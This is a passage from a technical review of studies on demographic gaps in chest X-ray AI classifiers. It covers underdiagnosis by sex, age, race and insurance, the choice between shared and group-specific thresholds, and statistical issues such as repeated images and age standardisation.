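In their better-known 2021 study, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reused these models to measure underdiagnosis. They retrained only the ChestX-ray14 model, which had lacked a "no finding" label. The three datasets together contain 707,626 images from 160,624 patients. The study reports 129,819 patients, but that total covers only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert.

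The underdiagnosis rate counts sick patients labeled "no finding" but not those labeled with the wrong disease, because it was chosen with triage in mind. If a program sorts the images waiting for a radiologist, a sick patient labeled "no finding" goes to the back of the queue. A patient with the wrong disease label still gets a doctor's attention, and the doctor can correct the mistake.

In MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid. The analysis left out patients on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65, because including them would largely have meant comparing patients by age.

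All four training settings could be compared for age and sex. The overdiagnosis rate in the table is the share of images without disease that the model fails to label "no finding".

| Training data | Highest underdiagnosis, by sex | Highest underdiagnosis, by age | Lowest overdiagnosis, by sex | Lowest overdiagnosis, by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Women | 0–20 | Women | 0–20 |
| CheXpert | Women | 20–40 | Women | 20–40 |
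| ChestX-ray14 | Men | Over 80 | Men | 0–20 |
| All three | Women | 0–20 | Women | 0–20 |

The models often made more mistakes on patients who belonged to two of the affected groups than on those who belonged to one. In MIMIC-CXR, Hispanic women had a higher underdiagnosis rate than White women. The highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. Group size alone does not explain these differences, since the smallest combined groups did not consistently have the highest rates.

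The confidence intervals around these rates are too narrow for judging a gap. The team trained each model five times from different random starting points, tested it on the same patients each time, and calculated the intervals from the five results. The intervals therefore reflect how much the rates vary between training runs, but not how much they would vary with a different sample of patients. That omission matters most for the small groups, although the team excluded those with 15 or fewer members.

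Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues offer several reasons why ChestX-ray14 shows the opposite pattern. The test set has only 37 images labeled "no finding" from patients over 80. The rate for that group depends on its images with disease, of which there were probably even fewer, perhaps 30. With 30 images, sampling error alone could move the rate by 15 points or more in either direction.

Small numbers can't explain the reversal by sex, because 44% of the images are of women. The other possible reasons apply to both sexes. ChestX-ray14 has no side views, and its labels come from different software. It shares only seven disease labels with the other two datasets, so its "no finding" label rules out a different set of diseases. The NIH Clinical Center is a research hospital, so it selects its patients by illness. The study did not test which of these differences matters and calls for further work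 on the question.

### Why the authors ruled out noise

A model could also underdiagnose a group because it makes more mistakes of every kind for that group. Suppose that a model labels 20% of sick patients as healthy and 30% of healthy patients as sick. If worse images in one group flipped the model's answer for a random 10% of its patients, that group's error rates would rise to 26% and 34%.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis, as the table shows for young patients in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The same pattern appeared in the combined groups and in every dataset, except among the youngest and oldest ChestX-ray14 patients. The models labeled patients in the underdiagnosed groups "no finding" more readily, whether or not they were sick. The researchers call this selective underdiagnosis and consider it more worrying than noise,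 because doctors already underdiagnose some of the same groups and a model trained on their reports could make that worse.

The pattern is good evidence that random error is not the main cause. It does not show that the model is worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones in these groups, because a shared threshold that suits one group better than another would produce the same pattern.

A third measure gives a different ranking of the groups. The false discovery rate here is the chance that a patient is ill, given that the model has answered "no finding". By this measure, the models did better for women than for men and better for younger patients than for older ones. An invented example shows how this can happen:

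| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Sick / healthy | 200 / 800 | 800 / 200 |
| Underdiagnosis rate | 30% | 15% |
| Overdiagnosis rate | 20% | 40% |
| Sick patients labeled "no finding" | 60 | 120 |
| Healthy patients labeled "no finding" | 640 | 120 |
| False discovery rate | 9% | 50% |

A sick younger patient is twice as likely to be missed as a sick older one. But a "no finding" result is much more likely to be correct for a younger patient, because fewer younger patients are sick. When groups differ in prevalence, no imperfect classifier can equalise all three rates, so which group a study reports as disadvantaged depends partly on the measure it uses. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that, for triage, the underdiagnosis rate should be equal across groups even if prevalence is not.

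Their findings drew published criticism over how much of the gap comes from the mix of patients in the test data, and they replied to it. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* reports one result that supports the critics. The gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate changed little when a model trained on MIMIC-CXR was tested on CheXpert patients, or the reverse, although the two training sets differ considerably.

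### Care settings and rare findings

A model may also do worse in some care settings than others, such as in the emergency department than on a ward. *The Subgroup Imperative* (Ahluwalia, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) reported an external test of chest X-ray classifiers that found performance gaps between patient groups, care settings and pathologies. Looking at patients and settings together is useful because they overlap. At Mount Sinai, for example, ward and emergency patients differed in both pneumonia rates and X-ray machines.

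The test images were consecutive adult radiographs from a three-site Canadian hospital system, according to RSNA's *Trillium Health Partners Adult Posteroanterior Chest Radiograph External Test Set (2016–2020)* (2023). Consecutive sampling avoids the selection by illness that complicates ChestX-ray14. However, the set contains only PA images, so it mostly leaves out patients too ill to stand. It also excludes images that at least one classifier could not read, though these would also be failures in a working hospital.

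The type of finding matters most when the finding is rare. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, measured how often a classifier missed the 13 rarest of 40 findings in MIMIC-CXR. Their basic model missed 86% of these cases overall. The miss rate in the worst-off group was 91% when patients were grouped by sex or insurance, 95% by age and 96% by race. Almost everyone with a rare finding was therefore at high risk of being missed, and the gaps between groups were fairly small in comparison.

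The gaps looked larger in VinDr-CXR, with 82% of cases missed in the worst age group and 67% overall. But the test set contained only 56 cases of the five rare findings, and 69% of the patients had no recorded age. The miss rates also depend heavily on the decision threshold. For another of the team's models, lowering it cut the miss rate from 47% to 27% without retraining.

### Models that learn from images and text

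The classifiers discussed so far learned from labels that software or doctors had extracted from reports. Many newer systems start from a foundation model, a large network that researchers train on broad data and can then adapt to different tasks.

*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* compares three classifiers built on an image-only foundation model with one trained directly on CheXpert. The foundation-model classifiers performed worse overall and had substantially larger gaps by sex and race. Their Youden's J (sensitivity minus the false positive rate) was 7% to 8% below the all-group average for women on "no finding" and 11% to 12% below it for Black patients on pleural effusion.

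Vision-language models learn from images together with text. CheXzero, for example, learned by matching MIMIC-CXR images to their reports, without diagnostic labels. To check an image for pneumonia, it compares the image with the sentences "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia" and scores the image by which sentence matches better. If diagnostic labels were the source of the gaps, a model trained without those labels might have smaller gaps.

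#### CheXzero and the radiologists

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 CheXpert images. CheXzero detected the three findings the paper highlights about as well as the radiologists or better, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94. But the gaps between patient groups in missed cases were much larger for CheXzero than for the radiologists, particularly between White men and Black women.

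This comparison suggests that the gaps don't simply reflect which patients are hard to diagnose, but it rests on few patients. Black patients account for about 5% of CheXpert's images, which would be around 36 of the 666, and only some of those would have a given finding. Yang and colleagues also averaged the three radiologists' assessments. If one radiologist missed findings in more women and another in more men, their gaps would partly cancel, whereas CheXzero's gaps weren't averaged with any others.

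The reported p-values, as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, are not conclusive. A test run directly on so few images could hardly produce a value that small. It probably comes from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same images. If so, more resampling would shrink it further, even without new patients.

The pattern on MIMIC-CXR was close to that of the 2021 study. CheXzero labeled sick patients as healthy more often if they were women, aged 18 to 40, or Black, and the rate was even higher for Black women. The rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80. CheXzero was trained on images from MIMIC-CXR, so this is not an external test.

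Yang and colleagues examined 48 findings in PadChest, an external dataset. The share of missed cases differed by more than 5 percentage points between men and women for 31 findings, and by more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 for 45 findings. The largest sex gap was 24 points, for multiple nodules. With only 102 such images, split evenly between the sexes, sampling error would be at least 12 points in either direction, so the published interval of 22.5 to 26.0 is far too narrow. The largest age gap was 100 points, for tracheostomy tubes, a support device that appeared in 163 images across all ages. The age gap across 45 of the 48 findings is much more convincing than either of these extremes.

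CheXzero, which was trained without labels, had smaller performance gaps on the MIMIC-CXR test images than a conventional classifier of about the same accuracy, but generally larger gaps on the four outside datasets.

#### When every group has the same findings

Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, balanced their test images so that differences in findings between patient groups could not cause gaps in performance. They drew 72 images from ChestX-ray14 for each of the 84 combinations of two sexes, three age bands, seven findings and whether the finding was present, so every patient group had the same findings in the same proportions. They then asked five small open models a yes-or-no question about each of the 6,048 images.

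They found no significant difference by sex or age after correcting for 16 comparisons. The sample was large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. This fits the view that differences in findings cause many of the reported gaps, but the dataset is the one where the usual pattern had already reversed. The age bands were also broad (0–40, 40–60 and over 60), which would dilute any gap specific to teenagers or people over 80.

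Several of the models also performed too poorly to be informative. Qwen2.5-VL and HuatuoGPT-Vision scored 52% and 53%, when guessing would score 50%. MedVLM-R1 answered "no" to 98.6% of the questions. A model that nearly always answers "no" misses sick patients of both sexes and every age at about the same rate, but this doesn't make it fair in any useful sense.

Error rates differed greatly between diagnoses. Qwen2.5-VL and HuatuoGPT-Vision detected none of the 432 pneumothoraces, while MedGemma detected 38% and Lingshu 67%. Qwen2.5-VL also missed every pleural effusion. MedGemma had the best overall accuracy at 70%, but its 95% sensitivity for atelectasis (partial lung collapse) came with a false positive rate of 68%.

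Kale and Bajwa did a good job of ruling out simple explanations for the missed pneumothoraces. Qwen2.5-VL gave no positive answer under any of four question formats, and neither failing model found a pneumothorax in 100 full-resolution images. A version of Qwen2.5-VL ten times larger found 19 of the 432. Both smaller models also found none in a separate dataset in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax, even among the 144 largest. Yet a simple classifier fitted to their internal features reached an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75 on that dataset, so the features contained some evidence of pneumothorax, but it never changed the models' answers.

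### Which patterns recur and which reverse

The table lists the largest gaps that these studies report. It mixes several measures, so the sizes are not comparable from row to row.

| Study | Data | Measure | Largest gap | Groups affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, 2020 | MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 | Sensitivity | By age, 100 points (emphysema, ChestX-ray14); by race, 44 points (pneumonia, MIMIC-CXR) | Most often women, Hispanic and Medicaid patients; age groups vary |
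| Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, 2021 | Same three datasets | Underdiagnosis rate | Highest rates in patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid (MIMIC-CXR) | Women, young, Black, Hispanic and Medicaid patients; men and over-80s in ChestX-ray14 |
| *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* | CheXpert | Youden's J | 11–12% below average (pleural effusion) | Black patients; women for "no finding" |
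| Yang and colleagues | MIMIC-CXR | Underdiagnosis rate | About 20 points by age, among women | Women, ages 18–40, Black patients |
| Yang and colleagues | PadChest | Share of cases missed | By age, 100 points (tracheostomy tube); by sex, 24 points (multiple nodules) | Varies by finding |
| Pham and colleagues | MIMIC-CXR | Share of rare findings missed | 96% in the worst-off racial group, 86% overall | Worst-off group on each covariate |
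| Kale and Bajwa | ChestX-ray14, matched by finding | Answers to yes-or-no questions | No significant gap by sex or age | None found |

The most consistent result is that the models underdiagnose women and younger adults more often. This occurs in both MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and in MIMIC-CXR it occurs with two very different kinds of model. In ChestX-ray14, the sex and age differences are both reversed. Within CheXpert, the age pattern also depends on the measure, because patients over 80 were also among those for whom the 2020 models most often had low sensitivity.

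Despite the number of studies, all the evidence on race comes from two American hospitals, and the evidence on insurance comes only from the one in Boston. The 2020 and 2021 studies also share their MIMIC-CXR models, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The models make more mistakes on Black and Hispanic patients in several of these comparisons, but we can't yet tell from these datasets whether the same would happen at a third hospital.

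## Is the model worse for some groups, or is the shared threshold wrong for them?

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues applied a single threshold to all patients, chosen to maximise the F1 score. At a shared threshold, a model can miss more disease in one group for two reasons. It may be worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones in that group, which calls for a better model. Or it may separate them equally well but give the whole group lower scores, which a different threshold for that group would correct.

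### Two causes of the same missed cases

Suppose a model's scores follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 1. In group A, healthy patients average 0 and sick patients average 2. In group B, every score is 0.5 lower. In group C, healthy patients average 0, as in group A, but sick patients average 1.5.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, healthy / sick | 0 / 2 | −0.5 / 1.5 | 0 / 1.5 |
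| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Sensitivity / false positive rate at threshold 1 | 84% / 16% | 69% / 7% | 69% / 16% |
| Sensitivity / false positive rate at threshold 0.5 | 93% / 31% | 84% / 16% | 84% / 31% |

At a threshold of 1, groups B and C both have a sensitivity of 69%, so a study that counts only missed cases can't distinguish them. AUROC can, because it depends on the distance between the healthy and sick curves, not on where they lie. In groups A and B, a random sick patient scores on average 2 points more than a random healthy one. The standard deviation of that difference is √2, so the sick patient scores higher 92% of the time, which is an AUROC of 0.92. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 for group B alone gives it the error rates that group A has at 1. The same change gives group C the same sensitivity as group B but nearly twice the false alarm rate.

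*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* reports a pattern much like that of groups A and B for a DenseNet-121 tested on MIMIC-CXR. For "no finding", the model's AUROC was 0.85 for both White and Black patients. It labeled 25% of Black patients' images with disease "no finding", compared with 19% for White patients, but it also correctly labeled more of Black patients' healthy images (80% against 75%). For pleural effusion, both its sensitivity (79% against 84%) and its false positive rate (15% against 22%) were lower for Black patients. The paper concludes that most of these shifts make the model different for some groups, not better or worse, but that they would still matter in a clinic because more sick patients from one group would go undiagnosed.

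Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, found the same contrast with only one image per patient. Their model's underdiagnosis rate differed significantly between racial groups, while its AUROC did not. The AUROC result is weak evidence, though, because the test set had at most about 35 "no finding" images per group, which puts the standard error of each group's AUROC at roughly 0.05.

### How prevalence shifts the scores

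A model can give one group lower scores because the finding is rarer in that group. If its scores are calibrated, so that a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance of the finding, Bayes' rule gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = log(LR) + log(π / (1 − π))

where p is the score, π is the prevalence in the group and LR is how many times likelier the image's appearance is with the finding than without it. The last term is −2.20 at a prevalence of 10% and −1.39 at 20%. Two identical-looking images from groups with these prevalences should therefore differ by 0.81 in log-odds. If the image from the 20% group scores 0.50, the one from the 10% group should score 0.31.

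On the scale of the normal curves above, a shift of 0.81 in log-odds is the same as raising the threshold by about 0.41. A threshold that gives 84% sensitivity and a 16% false positive rate in the group with 20% prevalence would give 72% sensitivity and an 8% false positive rate in the group with 10% prevalence, even though the AUROC would be 0.92 in both.

A difference in prevalence alone can produce unequal error rates only if the model can tell the groups apart. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, consider two groups that differ only in the prevalence of a finding, which looks the same in both. A model with no information about group membership then has the same error rates in both groups, however much prevalence differs. If the model does have that information, its best possible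 predictions generally have unequal error rates.

Chest X-rays carry information about group membership. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) predicted recorded race from RAD-DINO's unmodified features with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89. A classifier's scores can also differ between racial groups without it using race itself. For example, if one group is younger and younger patients have fewer effusions, a classifier that responds to visible signs of age could give that group lower effusion scores.

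The MIMIC-CXR results above match the formula's prediction, at least in direction. Effusions appear in 16% of Black patients' images and 27% of White patients', a difference of 0.66 in log-odds. The model called a smaller share of Black patients' images positive, both among images that showed an effusion and among those that didn't.

Whether a shared threshold is wrong in such a case depends on its purpose. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) derives the best threshold from how bad each kind of error is. If missing an effusion is four times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should act whenever the chance of an effusion is above 20%, whichever group the patient belongs to. If scores are calibrated in every group, a shared threshold of 20% does this. Equalizing error rates, or equalizing underdiagnosis as Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues want for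 triage, would require acting at a lower risk in one group than in another.

If the scores are calibrated in one group but too low in another, the shared threshold is also wrong by the cost standard. AUROC can't reveal this, because equal AUROCs with unequal error rates can occur both when the model estimates everyone's risk correctly and when it underestimates risk for a whole group.

### Race gaps within two hospitals

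The evidence so far came from single models and one or two labels. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models, one for each combination of nine public encoders and 13 findings. Each model is a logistic regression on the encoder's fixed features, much like CheXNet's last layer. The researchers set each model's threshold to catch 80% of the positive validation images and used that threshold for every patient at every hospital.

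They defined the gap as the highest group value minus the lowest. Since sampling error alone produces such a gap, they needed to know how large it would be if the model worked equally well for every group:

1. They drew patients at random from the test set, with replacement, until they had as many as the test set contains. Each patient came with all of their images.
2. They calculated the AUROC or error rate of each group in this new sample and subtracted the same group's value in the real test set. Only sampling error remains after the subtraction.
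3. They took the highest of these errors minus the lowest, which is a gap due to chance.
4. They repeated this 1,000 times and checked how often the chance gap was at least as large as the real one.

They also corrected for the number of models tested. The table gives the results by race within each hospital, with medians across the 117 models.

| Hospital data | Measure | Observed gap | Gap expected by chance | Models with a significant gap |
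|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | AUROC | 0.060 | 0.046 | 0 |
| MIMIC-CXR | False positive rate | 0.118 | 0.038 | 107 |
| CheXpert | AUROC | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0 |
| CheXpert | False positive rate | 0.059 | 0.029 | 54 |

In MIMIC-CXR, for every 100 images without the finding, the typical model raised about 12 more false alarms in one racial group than in another. Among patients who shared a hospital, X-ray view and age band, the average gap in false positive rate was still significant in 88 models.

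If shifted scores cause the gaps, the group with the lowest false positive rate should also have the lowest sensitivity. In MIMIC-CXR, this held in 60 models, about twice the 29 expected if the two rankings were unrelated. The Hispanic group most often had the lowest rates. In CheXpert, it held in 48 models, against an expected 39, which is much less convincing given that all the models share the same test patients. No race gap in sensitivity was significant in either hospital, perhaps because far fewer images have a finding than lack it. The evidence for a shift is therefore stronger for false positive rates than for sensitivity.

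The clearest example comes from patients under 40 in MIMIC-CXR. Median sensitivity was 50% for Hispanic patients and 70% for White patients, and median false positive rates were 13% and 28%. If the scores of sick and healthy patients follow normal curves of equal width, these rates imply AUROCs of about 0.79 for Hispanic patients and 0.78 for White patients. The models would then separate sick from healthy patients about equally well in both groups, even though they miss half of the cases among Hispanic patients and 30% among White patients. This is only a rough check, because each figure is a median over many models.

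Results by sex were similar. The false positive rate differed significantly between men and women in 93 of the 117 models in MIMIC-CXR and in 55 in CheXpert, but in none of the 54 models tested on ChestX-ray14. AUROC differed significantly by sex only in PadChest, in 8 of 54 models. Seven of those eight detect cardiomegaly, and their AUROC was 0.023 to 0.036 higher for women.

#### Age gaps in AUROC

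Unlike the gaps by race and sex, the age gap also appears in how well the models rank patients. Within hospitals, it was significant in AUROC for 64 of the 117 models and in false positive rate for 116. AUROC also differed by insurance, but none of these gaps remained significant within age bands.

New thresholds can't remove an AUROC gap, and a better model might not either. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues did not expect equal AUROCs across age groups, because diagnosis is often harder at some ages than at others. Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible predictor can perform differently in two groups whose patients differ. An AUROC gap by age could mean that the model learned too little from some age groups, or that their images are harder to classify.

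#### Changing what the encoder learns from

Lotfinia and colleagues then tried to change the gaps by changing the encoder. They trained 22 encoders on MIMIC-CXR images using three methods: matching two altered versions of the same image, predicting the 13 findings, and matching images to reports. They trained some encoders on a racially balanced subset, and others on reports without words for race, sex and age or on reports with an added sentence stating all three. They also used an untrained encoder with random weights.

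| Encoder | Models with a significant race gap in false positive rate | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the natural mix of patients | 146 of 156 | 0.089 |
| Trained on racially balanced images | 75 of 78 | 0.096 |
| Trained on reports without demographic words | 25 of 26 | 0.092 |
| Trained on reports that name race, sex and age | 26 of 26 | 0.102 |
| Random weights | 13 of 13 | 0.093 |

These gaps are averages over the two hospitals. None of the 299 models had a significant race gap in AUROC in either one.

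The random encoder gives the strongest evidence that the false positive gaps don't depend on what an encoder learned about race. But the experiment balanced only the encoder's training data. The logistic regression on top was still trained on unbalanced images from several hospitals, so the results don't show what balancing all the training data would do.

The encoder's training method affected the race gap in false positive rate. Over all test patients, the gap differed significantly between report matching and one of the other two methods in 54 comparisons, and report matching had the smaller gap in 51 of them. It also had the better AUROC overall. Balancing the images, by contrast, significantly increased the gap in 7 of 78 comparisons and reduced it in 8.

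### Could the test have missed a difference in ranking?

The lack of significant AUROC gaps does not show that the models rank images equally well in every racial group. In the median MIMIC-CXR model, a gap had to exceed about 0.082 to be significant, even before the correction for multiple tests, and the median observed gap was 0.060. In CheXpert, the threshold was 0.065 and the median observed gap was 0.034. The test would usually miss an AUROC difference of 0.05, which would be large enough to matter to patients.

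The researchers tested how often they could detect a real gap by damaging the models' scores on purpose. They shuffled the race labels among patients, so that any differences between groups were due to chance, and then added random noise to the scores of the smallest group. Noise that produced a median AUROC gap of 0.042 led to p < 0.05 in only 25% of tests, and noise that produced a median gap of 0.078 did so in 64%.

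The 117 models without a significant gap all use the same patients, so they are not 117 separate confirmations. Only 552 of those patients are Hispanic, and if the sample happens to hide a real difference, it could do so in every model.

For common labels, other results limit how large the difference could be. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics* compared White, Black and Asian patients and found AUROC gaps of only 0.01 to 0.02 for "no finding" and pleural effusion in both hospitals. The gaps are much less certain for rarer findings.

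Gupta and colleagues report AUROC differences by race for findings such as consolidation, lung lesions and pneumonia. They fitted several kinds of classifier to RAD-DINO's features and tested them on MIMIC-CXR images, which they resampled to balance the groups while maintaining disease prevalence. The differences varied with the finding and the classifier, and the classifier with the best overall AUROC did not consistently have smaller differences. These results are a reason not to assume that a model ranks patients equally well in every group. However, the study did not compare the differences with those expected by chance, and resampling a small group repeats its images without adding new patients.

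### Pooled hospitals and repeated images

When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled the test patients from all hospitals, the race gap in AUROC became significant in 40 of the 117 models. In the pooled data, all the Hispanic patients and three quarters of the Black patients are from MIMIC-CXR, collected in Boston, while three quarters of the Asian patients are from CheXpert, collected at Stanford. Comparing Hispanic with Asian patients therefore largely means comparing patients from two different hospitals.

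The resulting gaps can be large. In the pooled data, the RAD-DINO model for pneumothorax wrongly flagged 34% of the images without a pneumothorax from Asian patients and 11% of those from Hispanic patients. Across all models, the median race gap in false positive rate was 21.0 percentage points in the pooled data, compared with 11.8 in MIMIC-CXR and 5.9 in CheXpert.

For AUROC, the effect of pooling is less clear than the drop from 40 models to none suggests. The median gap was almost the same in MIMIC-CXR alone (0.060) as in the pooled data (0.059), but the gap expected by chance was larger in MIMIC-CXR because the groups were smaller. Some of the 40 gaps probably disappeared because they came from differences between hospitals, and others because the groups in MIMIC-CXR were too small to confirm them.

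Repeated images of the same patient can also make chance differences between groups look real. The MIMIC-CXR test set has about four images per patient. If the model mistakes a patient's old scar for a lesion, it may produce four false positives, and a statistical test that treats the images as independent counts them as four pieces of evidence.

To measure this, the team reused the shuffled race labels, this time without added noise. A sound test should give p < 0.05 about 5% of the time on shuffled labels.

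| Measure | p < 0.05 when resampling patients | p < 0.05 when counting images |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 6% | 13% |
| Sensitivity | 7% | 21% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 52% |

Counting images made about half of the false positive rate gaps appear significant when there was no real difference between the groups. Some findings from earlier studies that counted images may therefore be due to chance, but many hold up. Lotfinia and colleagues rechecked 21 published gaps in error rates from chest X-ray studies, widening the range expected by chance to allow for repeated images, and 16 remained significant. One was the 12.2-percentage-point gap in underdiagnosis that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had found between groups defined by race and sex in MIMIC-CXR. The gap expected by chance was 3.6 points after the adjustment.

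### A threshold for each group

If a group's scores are shifted, the obvious remedy is a different threshold for that group. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the thresholds before retraining a model, but they did not test any method of changing them.

Pham and colleagues chose new thresholds for rare findings without changing the model's scores. They aimed to catch as many cases as possible in the worst-off group, provided that at least 5% of the positive results were correct. All patients shared the same threshold for each finding. In VinDr-CXR, the miss rate in the worst-off age group fell from 63% to 13%, but the number of positive labels for rare findings rose from 4.9 to 38.9 per 100 images. In MIMIC-CXR, positive labels rose from 6.4 to 19.3 per 100, and the miss rate in the worst-off racial group fell only from 95% to 88%. The VinDr-CXR figures are very uncertain because many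 groups had five or fewer cases of a rare finding.

Separate thresholds for each group can in principle avoid this many alarms. A model's ROC curve shows its sensitivity and false positive rate at every possible threshold. If two groups have the same curve, as groups A and B do, setting each group's threshold to reach the same point on it makes both error rates equal across the groups. The model still separates sick from healthy patients as well as before in each group.

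This doesn't work for group C, whose curve lies below group A's. A threshold of 0.75 gives group C a sensitivity of 77% and a false positive rate of 23%. To give group A the same rates, a hospital could keep group A's threshold at 1 and replace the model's answer with a coin toss for about 20% of group A's patients. That would equalise the error rates by harming group A without helping group C.

Similarly, *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) found that training methods that equalised both error rates did so by worsening performance for all groups. The paper instead explores maximising performance in the worst-off group, even if other groups do better.

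Even where the curves match, a group may have too few images to set its own threshold accurately. If a hospital sets a threshold to catch 80% of a group's cases using only 25 images with the finding, the sensitivity for new patients could easily be 10 points off. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that this uncertainty is worst for combined groups, whose number grows exponentially with the number of covariates. Lotfinia's four racial groups, two sexes, four age bands and three kinds of insurance make 96 combinations, which would need 1,248 thresholds for 13 findings. The 552 Hispanic test patients would average 23 in each of their 24 combinations, and only some of them would have any given finding.

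Equalising the underdiagnosis rate alone is easier, because the curves don't need to match. But this could create large gaps in overdiagnosis, and the hospital would still need to know which group each patient belongs to. Race is missing for many patients in MIMIC-CXR, and for others the recorded race may differ between admissions, so Lotfinia and colleagues used the value that appeared most often. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that racial categories have no clear boundaries and that how people describe their own race can vary with age, income and how long they have lived in a society. A patient's result could therefore change depending on which race was recorded.

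Even with perfect records, racial thresholds would still face an ethical objection, since two patients with identical images and scores could get different answers because of their race. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues cite a 2020 article by Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones that called for reconsidering race corrections in clinical algorithms, and separate thresholds would be another such correction. The counterargument is that a shared threshold isn't neutral either if the model underestimates risk for one group.

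Some corrections don't require knowing patients' race. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains that if a finding is rarer at a new hospital but looks the same, the hospital can keep the model and adjust its scores with Bayes' rule. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) proposes estimating the local prevalence from sources such as medical records, recalibrating the scores to it and then checking the result on local images. This corrects for a shift across the whole hospital, but not for differences between groups within it. To address those differences, a hospital could set thresholds by X-ray view, which depends on how staff took the image and not on who the patient is.

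## What remains of the gaps when age and disease prevalence are accounted for?

Older patients' chest X-rays show disease more often. In MIMIC-CXR, pleural effusion appears in 17.2% of the images of patients under 60 and 29.8% of the images of older patients, according to *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026). Cardiomegaly rises from 15.3% to 24.0%, and "no finding" drops by 17 percentage points. Prevalence also differs by race. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports cardiomegaly in 18.3% of Black patients, 12.9% of Asian patients and 11.5% of White patients, and notes that such differences could confound comparisons between groups. Black patients in the American datasets are also younger on average, so age may explain part of a performance gap between racial groups.

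### Comparing groups at the same age mix

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they compare death rates in a young country and an old one. Their usual solution, direct standardisation, also works for a classifier's error rates. It starts from the fact that a group's sensitivity is a weighted average of its sensitivity in each age band:

S(g) = Σₐ w(a, g) · S(a, g)

S(a, g) is the sensitivity for patients of group g in age band a, and w(a, g) is the share of that group's patients with the finding who fall in that band. Direct standardisation keeps each group's S(a, g) but gives every group the same weights, for example the age mix of all patients with the finding. Any remaining gap can't come from differences in the groups' mix of age bands.

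Suppose a model detects 60% of effusions in younger patients and 80% in older ones, whichever group they belong to.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, younger / older | 0.60 / 0.80 | 0.60 / 0.80 |
| Effusion patients, younger / older | 50% / 50% | 20% / 80% |
| Overall sensitivity | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Sensitivity if both groups had a 50/50 mix | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Sensitivity if both groups had a 20/80 mix | 0.76 | 0.76 |

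The six-point gap disappears whenever both groups are given the same age mix, so the model's miss rate at a given age is the same in both groups. That rate is 40% for younger patients and 20% for older ones. Out of every 100 people with an effusion in each group, the model misses 30 in group 1 and 24 in group 2, and it still misses those six extra people after the rates are standardised. The standardised result only suggests looking for the fault in how the model handles younger patients rather than group 1.

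Sensitivity should be weighted by the age mix of the images with the finding, and the false positive rate by the age mix of the images without it. The overall age mix, which most papers report, is wrong for both. Patients under 60 account for 41% of the MIMIC-CXR training images, but at the prevalences above they account for about 29% of the images with an effusion and 45% of the images without one.

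The choice of shared age mix matters when the gap varies with age. If group 1's sensitivities were 0.50 and 0.85 instead, its standardised sensitivity would be 2.5 points lower than group 2's at a 50/50 mix and 2 points higher at a 20/80 mix. A single standardised number would hide that one group has lower sensitivity among young patients and the other among old patients.

AUROC doesn't split up in this way, because many of the patient pairs used to calculate it include a younger patient and an older one. To adjust it for age, researchers have to reweight or resample the images and recalculate it.

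Pfohl and colleagues propose a variant that reweights the whole population to resemble one group. Each patient's weight is proportional to the chance that someone with the same value of the control variable, such as age, belongs to that group. In the example, if the groups have equal numbers of effusion patients, younger patients get a weight of 50/70 and older ones 50/130. The reweighted population then has a 50/50 age mix and a sensitivity of 0.70, the same as group 1's. A difference between the two sensitivities would mean that age doesn't account for the whole gap.

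### The dispute in *Nature Medicine*

In 2022, *Nature Medicine* published two letters criticising the underdiagnosis study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, along with their reply. According to Lotfinia and colleagues' summary, Mukherjee and colleagues argued in one letter that researchers must account for confounding factors before attributing a difference to a group. The example above shows why this is right, but the argument is about the cause of a gap. It doesn't show that adjustment would remove the gap, or that the classifier didn't miss the patients behind it.

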